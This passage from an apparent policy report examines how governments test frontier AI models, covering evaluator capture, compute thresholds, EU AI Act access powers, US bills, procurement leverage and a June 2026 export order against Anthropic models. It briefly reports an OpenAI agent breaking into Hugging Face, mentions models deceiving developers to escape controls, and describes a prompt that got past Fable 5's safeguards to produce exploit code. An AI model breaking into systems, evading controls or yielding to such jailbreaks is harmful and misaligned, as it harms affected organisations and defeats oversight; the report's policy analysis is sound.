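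*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely sought regulation to keep out competitors, but warns that lawyers, doctors, schools and media companies, whose work AI may threaten, could also try to influence a central regulator. An evaluator that exaggerated a model's dangers to please those groups would serve the public no better than one that played them down.

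OpenAI's request for more money and support for the US center is hard to interpret. The company may want a friendly federal tester that can't compel it, especially if that helps it avoid state laws. But a better-funded center could hire more of its own experts and depend less on what OpenAI tells it, which is partly why Wei and colleagues suggest full funding for NIST. OpenAI's position on compulsory access and the center's right to publish would be more revealing, since a company that wanted a weak tester would oppose both.

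### Control by political superiors

An evaluator can also lose its independence to the politicians above it, who may want something different from what the industry wants. Collin Burns lost the US center's top job in April 2026, and Khanna wrote that many people believed the reason was the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, his former employer. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's milder account, that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall instead.

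Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director and still held the post in November.

If Burns lost the job because of politics, that was the opposite of capture by his former employer. An administration might defend the decision as a way to keep a developer's former employee from judging that developer's models. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the center kept Christiano, another former OpenAI employee. Other experts from the industry may now hesitate to take a job they could lose in four days.

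The reports from October and November that the center's officials would answer to the White House raise the same concern. Reuters reported that a White House official said three of them were being moved because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That month, the president also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar to coordinate policy across the government. ABC News reported that critics feared officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

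The argument about prominence has some merit. The center's tests seem to have had little influence on the June dispute over Anthropic's models, and testers who work near the president's advisers are more likely to be heard. The UK institute has benefited from similar close ties. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in 2025, and considers the institute more influential across government than its American counterpart.

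The UK institute still publishes critical findings about American models, while the White House has halted some of the US center's public reports. A center with a larger budget but no freedom to publish might inform the president well and the public hardly at all. An informal reporting line also makes it hard for Congress to find out who told the center to change or withhold a result.

Political control can also give companies a new way to influence a test. A developer on good terms with the White House might persuade officials to ignore a bad result, and officials might use a minor flaw as a reason to suspend the model of a developer they dislike. Laffont and Tirole's solution of rewarding honest reports would not help, because it assumes that the officials in charge want accurate reports.

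### Possible safeguards

Cooling-off periods require officials to wait before they join a company they dealt with, but in practice the gap can be very short. According to a register from DSIT (2026), the British government's head of AI incubation left on 31 March 2026 and started at the Tony Blair Institute on 13 April, after agreeing to stay out of certain commercial discussions while still a civil servant. The institute is a policy organisation, not a developer, but the example shows that officials can be subject to conditions on their conduct without having to wait long. American law generally lets former senior officials join a company immediately but bars them from lobbying their old agency for a year.

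A year's ban on joining any developer would be much stronger, but it would be expensive for people who could earn more than $1m a year at one, and many good testers might never apply. It would make more sense to limit the ban to the few people who negotiate agreements or approve reports. Staff who come from a developer could also sell their shares and stay out of tests of its models for a time. Ian Hogarth, the first chair of the British taskforce, agreed to sell his investments in Anthropic and three other AI companies. Governments can borrow experts instead of hiring them, but von Knebel points out that secondments raise the same revolving-door concerns.

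None of this would protect a director from the White House. A fixed term might do so if the law allowed dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, but in 2020 the US Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That agency can sue companies, so courts might rule differently on a body that only runs tests. The House bill would write the center into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish, and would order a study of moving it out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, War or State department, because Commerce's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. The president would still choose the cabinet secretary in charge, whichever department it joined.

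Legislatures can question evaluators, but they may struggle to arrange a meeting. On 7 September 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the UK institute's director that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then proposed a date during a recess, when members would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," and asked for a reply by 15 September.

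This is weak evidence about developers. The committee was studying AI, business and the workforce, and the delay began before the new director, Henry de Zoete, was named in August (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). But committees are among the few outside bodies that can question the institute's leaders directly, and their members can't ask about a refusal they don't know about. Ministers who won't name uncooperative developers in public could name them in private to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already see classified material.

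In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a public interest group should see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to take a company to court. If the regulator ignored a violation, the group could act, so a company would gain less by capturing the regulator. Other groups could compete for this role, which would make the group harder to capture too.

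The UK institute could try part of this without a new law. It could let a few vetted outsiders read its full reports and the list of requests that developers refused, and have those outsiders say publicly whether the published version was fair. Some would need security clearances, and all would bring their own loyalties to funders or to a view of AI. Developers might also share less if more people could see the results. The right to go to court would achieve little while access is voluntary.

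## Compute thresholds and legal duties to give access

A law can require a developer to give an evaluator access to a model it would rather not share. Outside readers and cooling-off periods can help keep the evaluator honest, but they can't secure that access. Lawmakers usually start with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply whether or not the developer agrees. They count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer does.

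Once a law requires access, the two sides may still bargain over what the developer hands over and how fast, but the developer now risks a fine if it refuses. In the worked example, the developer weighed the chance that a law would pass. Now it weighs the chance, q, that the government will punish a refusal. If the maximum fine is $600m, or 3% of revenue for a company with sales of $20bn, and testing is still worth $20m to the developer and still costs it $5m a day, the developer will accept at most (20 + 600q)/5 days. That is 64 days at q = 0.5 and 16 at q = 0.1. If the developer expects no punishment, it accepts four days, as it would without a law.

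### Counting the computation

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the computation that goes into training a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only those.

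For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This amount of compute is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, but only about a quarter of California's threshold of 10²⁶. To reach California's threshold with the same data, the model would need about 830 billion active parameters. The EU also imposes lighter duties on general-purpose models at a much lower threshold, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives as 10²³ FLOP.

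The compute thresholds also sort developers roughly by wealth. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14m and 10²⁶ FLOP about $140m.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so it can't claim to be surprised by its duties. An evaluator usually can't check the result, because developers of closed models rarely publish their parameter and token counts. The counting rules also matter, because a developer might stop its first training run just below the threshold and then train the model further. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that California adds retraining to the total.

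### What a threshold misses

Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a fixed threshold goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP using less than 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two years, which would put the new model below both the European and Californian thresholds.

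A finished model can also do more when users let it work for longer, as the UK institute's hacking tests showed, and this does not change the amount of computation used to train it. Adding run-time computation to the count would hardly help, because one 50-million-token attempt by the 200-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of its training computation.

Distillation leaves another gap, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and pass on much of the larger model's capability. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens of answers takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating those answers with the 200-billion-parameter model takes another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to about a quarter of the EU's threshold.

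The EU partly allows for exceptions to its compute threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of registered users. An alert from the Commission's scientific panel of 60 outside experts can lead to a designation, and Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* notes that a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert.

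The American alternative is to measure the danger directly, as Executive Order 14409 does with its classified hacking benchmark. A benchmark could catch a distilled or unusually efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But someone has to run the model to get a score, so an evaluator can't use a benchmark to decide which models to request. A benchmark also covers only some dangers, and a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will exceed a secret threshold. It would make more sense to use compute to decide which developers must give testers access, and then use the test results to decide what happens to the model.

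### Reporting, publishing and admitting an evaluator

The law may require a developer above a compute threshold to report facts to a government office, publish documents, or let a public body test the model. These duties have very different effects on an evaluator's bargaining power. When a developer reports or publishes, it still chooses and runs the tests. Of the three duties, only the duty to allow testing lets a public body look for something the developer missed or left out.

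| Law | Report to a government | Publish | Admit a government evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models that cross 10²⁵ FLOP, serious incidents, and information the Commission requests | A summary of the training data | Yes, if the Commission requests access |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | A safety framework and a report with each new model | No |
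| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents | A safety framework | No |

Carnegie Endowment (2025), written while the two state laws were still bills, describes the documents that developers would have to publish on how they assess and reduce risks and how they protect their models from theft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports an emerging consensus on rules of this kind. These rules are the easiest for developers to accept, since most of the leading ones already publish a safety framework.

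California's law gives evaluators some indirect help. A developer with more than $500m in annual revenue must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. This disclosure comes close to a public record of refusals, but a developer that refused the US center access could comply by naming a private firm that had tested the model.

The reporting duties cover fewer incidents than they seem to. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the state laws with a federal draft by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. Nobody was hurt when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a lawyer could argue that definitions like these did not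 cover the break-in.

### The EU's power to demand access

Of these three laws, only the AI Act gives a public body the right to test a closed model. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the Commission's powers under the Act: requests for documents and information (Article 91), evaluations (Article 92), orders to fix a problem (Article 93), and fines (Article 101).

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when a developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The request for access must give its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The office may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

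*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the office can ask for, including the weights, the source code, the machines that run the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state during a test. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have, a level of white-box access that evaluators who rely on voluntary access rarely get.

The same regulation addresses two ways a developer could formally cooperate and still obstruct a test. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity, so the developer can't prevent long tests by restricting usage. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal the test questions. If the Commission hires outside experts to run the test, it must look at their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to Future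 of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The maximum fine is €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The Commission can also issue an urgent order to keep a model off the European market if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. Losing the market may be a stronger threat than the fine, as it was for crop developers and investment banks. But a developer that expects trouble could launch elsewhere first and release the model in Europe later.

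The Act doesn't require the AI Office to test any model, and the office may have no right to test one before its release. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports lawyers' view that this exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. If the lawyers are right, the office could demand a model's weights only after its release.

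The Commission can reasonably reply that its guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and that the Act calls for developers to manage systemic risk throughout that life. But guidelines don't bind the EU's courts, which have not settled the question. For now, the UK institute, which has no legal powers, has a better record than the AI Office of seeing models before release.

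### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026. A separate EU law, the Digital Omnibus, caused some confusion by postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay did not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

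The office first used its powers three weeks later. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and describes them as a change from the office's earlier, very cooperative approach. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to know how developers protect against theft, how they monitor a model's use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. The Commission did not write to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

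After the summer's hacking incidents, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to Gao. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but according to Constantin, the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

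This is the clearest example so far of what a legal power adds. The US center could have asked for the same documents, but it could not have compelled a fuller answer if the first was inadequate.

The AI Office's publicly known actions all fall under Article 91. It does not appear to have demanded access to a model under Article 92 or fined a developer. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the powers took effect. The coming law may have encouraged that offer, though Anthropic was sharing the model with many defenders at the time.

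*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives some reasons to expect caution. In July, the office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and an official said it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. After the Commission announced an €890m fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price". A developer that takes such threats seriously will lower its estimate of q. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that urged the Commission to use its powers early, expected the first three to six months, of which four have now passed, to set the tone for years.

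### Three bills in Congress

No American federal law gives the US center a right to test models, but three bills would give someone that right or something close to it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

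| Bill | Who would test | What a developer would have to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verification organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Revised version from Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced by Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
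| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Allow tests before release and before internal use, and meet government standards | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

The original FRONTIER Act was announced on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have imposed duties that varied with a developer's size, including independent audits, risk-management plans and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would also have taken precedence over new state laws on the same subjects. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it.

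Under the MONITOR Act, a developer that refused a test could not expect approval to release its model. This is a very strong sanction, but a private verifier would get the access, and the government might see only the verifier's conclusions. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most for a government evaluator. Testers inside a company could examine a model before the company used it for its own research. The US center could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. However, most of this would start 18 months after the bill became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, testers would not arrive until about July 2028. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, so for more than a year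 the government could halt a model without the right to test it.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Congress to go beyond voluntary promises and require audits independent of the companies (ARI, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the bills' chances, although a president who favours self-policing could veto them. Even as threats in negotiations, the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would help the US center less than the SAFE AI Act, because a developer could expect to face a private verifier instead of the center if talks failed.

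### Britain's missing power to stop a release

In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked how the British government could delay or prohibit a model's release if the UK institute found that it posed a serious risk of helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, AI minister Narayan named no power to do either, and pointed to laws that apply when people use AI, including one that keeps risky suppliers out of public contracts.

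On 25 February, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could currently block an AI system before deployment. According to the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), he could think of one main example, the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 places on automated decisions. Those conditions protect people when, for instance, a bank's software turns down a loan, but they have little to do with whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. Narayan said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release.

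Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet, and called the combination of the institute's early tests and later enforcement "an appropriate starting position". But the early tests depend on developers' consent, and later enforcement can't recall a model whose weights are already public.

The minister's position had softened slightly by 8 July, when he told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but eWeek reported in August that the government had still not committed itself. eWeek also noted that a law would have to specify whether testers get only the underlying model or an agent with the tools, passwords and network access that make it dangerous. A test of the model alone would probably have missed what the institute's agents did in July.

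Researchers and legislators called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute at an event in Parliament on 7 September (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). A statutory footing could change very little if it only made the institute harder to abolish. By early December, the government had not introduced a law to compel access, and pre-deployment testing remained voluntary.

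Unlike an American duty to give access, a British one could also conflict with requests from the White House. If British law had required early access in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make the UK institute wait, the companies would have had to defy one of the two governments or delay their British launches. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so delay might have seemed the best option. Companies would find it harder to avoid a duty that Britain shared with the EU.

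### Cost and delay

Direct cost is a weak objection to compulsory testing for the largest developers. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140m at the prices above, while the compute to test a model on 500 long hacking attempts costs about $600,000. The objection is stronger near the EU's lower threshold, where a training run costs about $14m and the developer may have few lawyers or security staff.

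Waiting hurts developers much more than testing does, and a government could lengthen the wait by requiring tests it can't carry out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, points out that a testing requirement would bind only as far as the US center has the capacity to test. Suppose the law bans release without a test, developers finish 20 models a year, and the center can test 10. Either half the models wait or the center does two shallow tests in place of each thorough one. Letting developers launch once a deadline passes would prevent a queue, but it would encourage hurried decisions like those that may have made some drug reviews less safe.

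Compute thresholds offer a partial solution because a developer knows early that its model will cross one. The AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. If training takes four months, testers have most of that time to prepare their tools, arrange secure access and agree on a date. They could also test early checkpoints if the law clearly covered models still in training.

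### Rigid rules and lost candour

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports private verification, argued in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers. His criticism applies well to a law that lists particular tests, since models can outgrow a test within months, but less to a duty to give evaluators access, which lets them choose the tests. The compute threshold still needs updating. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, and California's technology department must review its definitions every year.

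A developer that can choose among private verifiers may choose the most lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch.

The objection about candour is harder to answer. A test's usefulness depends largely on information that nobody would think to demand. For example, an engineer might mention that a model behaved oddly in the third week of training, or suggest which filter to attack first. If the evaluator can also start a case that could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers will want to read every message before it goes out, and staff may write less down. OpenAI and Anthropic might have told a regulator less about their safeguards than they told the UK institute.

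There is little direct evidence either way. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and it considered the voluntary documents it received about the summer's incidents inadequate. Candour also varies under voluntary arrangements, as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 showed. Fear of fines may sometimes improve honesty, because the AI Act also punishes incorrect or misleading answers.

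A legislature could reduce the conflict by separating the testers from the officials who impose fines. Developers could share rough findings with the testers, and the law could bar the enforcement team from fining a developer solely on the basis of information it volunteered, unless it had lied or hidden a serious danger. The testers would keep the right to demand access to a model if talks failed. The AI Act already allows a structured dialogue before a formal request, but the AI Office conducts both, so a developer has to assume that anything it admits in the dialogue could later count against it.

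## Government purchasing and export controls as leverage

A government can pressure a developer without passing a new law. It can refuse to buy the developer's models, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could also use export controls to take a model off the market within hours. Agencies other than the evaluator hold both powers, so the evaluator benefits only if officials at those agencies care about testing.

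### A test as a condition of sale

The simplest purchasing condition would bar agencies from buying a model until the government evaluator confirmed that it had completed a test and had received what it asked for, such as a copy of the model without safeguards and enough time to use it. The model would not have to pass, since there is no agreed pass mark and the UK institute refuses to declare any system safe. A developer could still refuse access, but it would lose the sale.

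A developer could easily meet a condition like this without giving any pre-deployment access. It could release a model to the public in March, give it to the evaluator in April and sell it to the government in May. Agencies could avoid this by buying only from companies that had given the evaluator the agreed access before each recent major release. They could then use a new model on the day it came out, because the evaluator would already have tested it.

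Resellers are another difficulty, because governments buy much of their AI inside other companies' products. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law firm's commentary on a draft federal contract term, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to vouch for the AI provider behind its tool, even though it uses that provider under standard online terms it can't negotiate. A firm that size can't make Google submit to a test, so it can only switch to a developer that has already agreed to one.

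### What purchasing rules ask for

American rules for buying AI deal mostly with political bias, data and control. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to start putting its principles into contracts for language models. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, vendors must themselves supply a model's scores on tests of accuracy and bias, along with documents describing its training and the steps taken to reduce its risks.

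The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, has proposed a clause on protecting government data in language models. The first draft, in March 2026, would also have given the government a licence to use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the vendor's own safety policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the GSA retreated from that licence in the June version and let contractors keep trade secrets out of the documents they hand over. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins summarised it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The retreat suggests that a clause requiring tests would also be open to bargaining.

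The US center has one direct link to purchasing. In March 2026, it agreed to help GSA develop ways to evaluate models on USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announces planned guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments". Here the phrase seems to mean assessments done before an agency starts using a model, which could be months after the model's public release. The announcement mentions no compulsory test.

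The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security users. These agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing.

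The memorandum gives the defence secretary, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and it calls for a dedicated test range. But it never mentions the US center, and the commerce secretary is not among the officials it addresses. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, contrasts this with the Biden administration's approach, which ran voluntary testing through NIST. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, he and Horowitz write that the new policy brings testing in-house and makes it a term of the contract.

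| American measure | Main demand on the vendor | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office memorandum | Documents, test scores and terms on political neutrality | The vendor |
| GSA's proposed clause | Protection of government data | No known role for the US center |
| GSA's agreement with the US center | None in the announcement | Agencies, using methods the center helps develop |
| NSPM-11 | No power to disable or alter a system without approval | National security agencies |

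None of these measures is known to make a sale depend on a test by the US center.

In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 lets public bodies set technical requirements for what they buy and exclude suppliers that threaten national security. Parliament passed it days before the government founded the UK institute, so the Act gives the institute no role. A department could probably still make a completed test a condition of a chatbot contract, as long as the condition was proportionate. But rewarding companies that cooperate would conflict with the government's 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind, which set out its neutrality on public contracts.

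### How much a lost sale would hurt

The largest publicly known federal AI contracts are small compared with the developers' sales. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200m each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20bn that year, so its contract would have been about 1% of that even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount in 12 months. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. Classified contracts could raise the government's share of developers' sales, and a developer may value a cheap government deal for the business that follows.

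When no law is expected, the developer in the worked example accepts at most four days of testing. If it would also lose a $200m government contract by refusing, and half of the contract is profit, its maximum rises to (20 + 100)/5, or 24 days. But if the contract covers four major models and the developer would lose only a quarter of it by refusing a test of one, the maximum is nine days.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can survive without the federal government's business. In February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. In May, investors put $65bn into the company at a $965bn valuation. The known sums make it hard to believe Bove's (2026) claim, in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that Anthropic still relies heavily on federal contracts. But investors may have expected the dispute to end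 soon, so the funding round doesn't prove that the lost sales were harmless.

Requiring testing as a condition of government purchases would put more pressure on developers if the requirement extended to government contractors. Thousands of companies work for the Pentagon, including cloud providers, banks and manufacturers. If they had to use tested models for that work, many would find it simpler to use the same models for everything else. A developer that refused testing would then risk losing a large part of its private business as well as its federal sales.

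### FedRAMP as a precedent

The United States already has a purchasing condition of this kind for cloud computing. Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has run a common security review for cloud services that hold federal data. In the traditional process, the provider finds an agency to sponsor it and pays an accredited outside assessor to check hundreds of security measures. Other agencies can then reuse the result. Congress put the program into law in 2022.

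The biggest suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all accepted the condition and went through the review, partly because one approval let them sell to every agency. Authorisation has often taken a year or more, and providers' estimates of the cost have ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. That is a significant expense for a small software company but not for a developer that spends $140m on a training run.

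A year's delay would be much worse for AI models than for data storage. If a developer replaces its best model every six months and a review takes 12 months, agencies would always be at least two models behind. That would defeat the purpose of NSPM-11, which orders purchasing officials to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. In 2025, GSA began a faster version of FedRAMP with more automated checks and gave some AI services priority.

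Agencies also broke the rule requiring FedRAMP approval for cloud services. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office found that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP, and one reported using 90 cloud services that FedRAMP had not approved. Officials who need a tool have little reason to wait for a reviewer in another department. They would be just as tempted to get around an AI testing rule, especially if the best model were the only untested one.

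### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The main purchasing dispute of 2026 was over what the military could do with a model it had bought. The Pentagon wanted a contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of people in the United States. When they couldn't agree, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic challenged the label in federal court.

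The government argued that elected leaders and commanders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful missions the military carries out. If troops rely on a model, a company that can restrict it or switch it off has a say in military operations that nobody voted to give it. Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. A company is normally free to decide what it sells. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks in the commentary with Nguyen how the United States benefits from losing the technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

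The Pentagon could have bought from another company without labelling this one a security risk. The government had never applied that label to an American business before, and it looks more like a punishment than a judgment about the product's safety.

Anthropic was already cooperating with the US center on testing, but this did not protect its federal business. A purchasing condition gives developers a reason to accept tests only if accepting them makes a sale more likely, and Anthropic lost its federal sales anyway over a disagreement about something other than testing. The ban also seems to have had limits. According to Bove, the approved users of Mythos 5 included federal agencies by the end of June. Developers know that the government finds it hard to keep up a boycott of a product it wants.

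### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted defenders. Relations with security officials were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, but Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before the launch.

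Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reportedly supplied the information that led to the order. Its researchers found a prompt that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

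On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said the government gave it 90 minutes. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, and by 10 pm both models were offline everywhere. The letter restricted only foreign nationals, but its purpose was probably to get the models withdrawn entirely. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's account of a call that night, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the models would have to come down and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

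### The legal instrument and the stated reason

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal bases: a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, and a provision of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export-control expert said the department had never used the 2018 power before.

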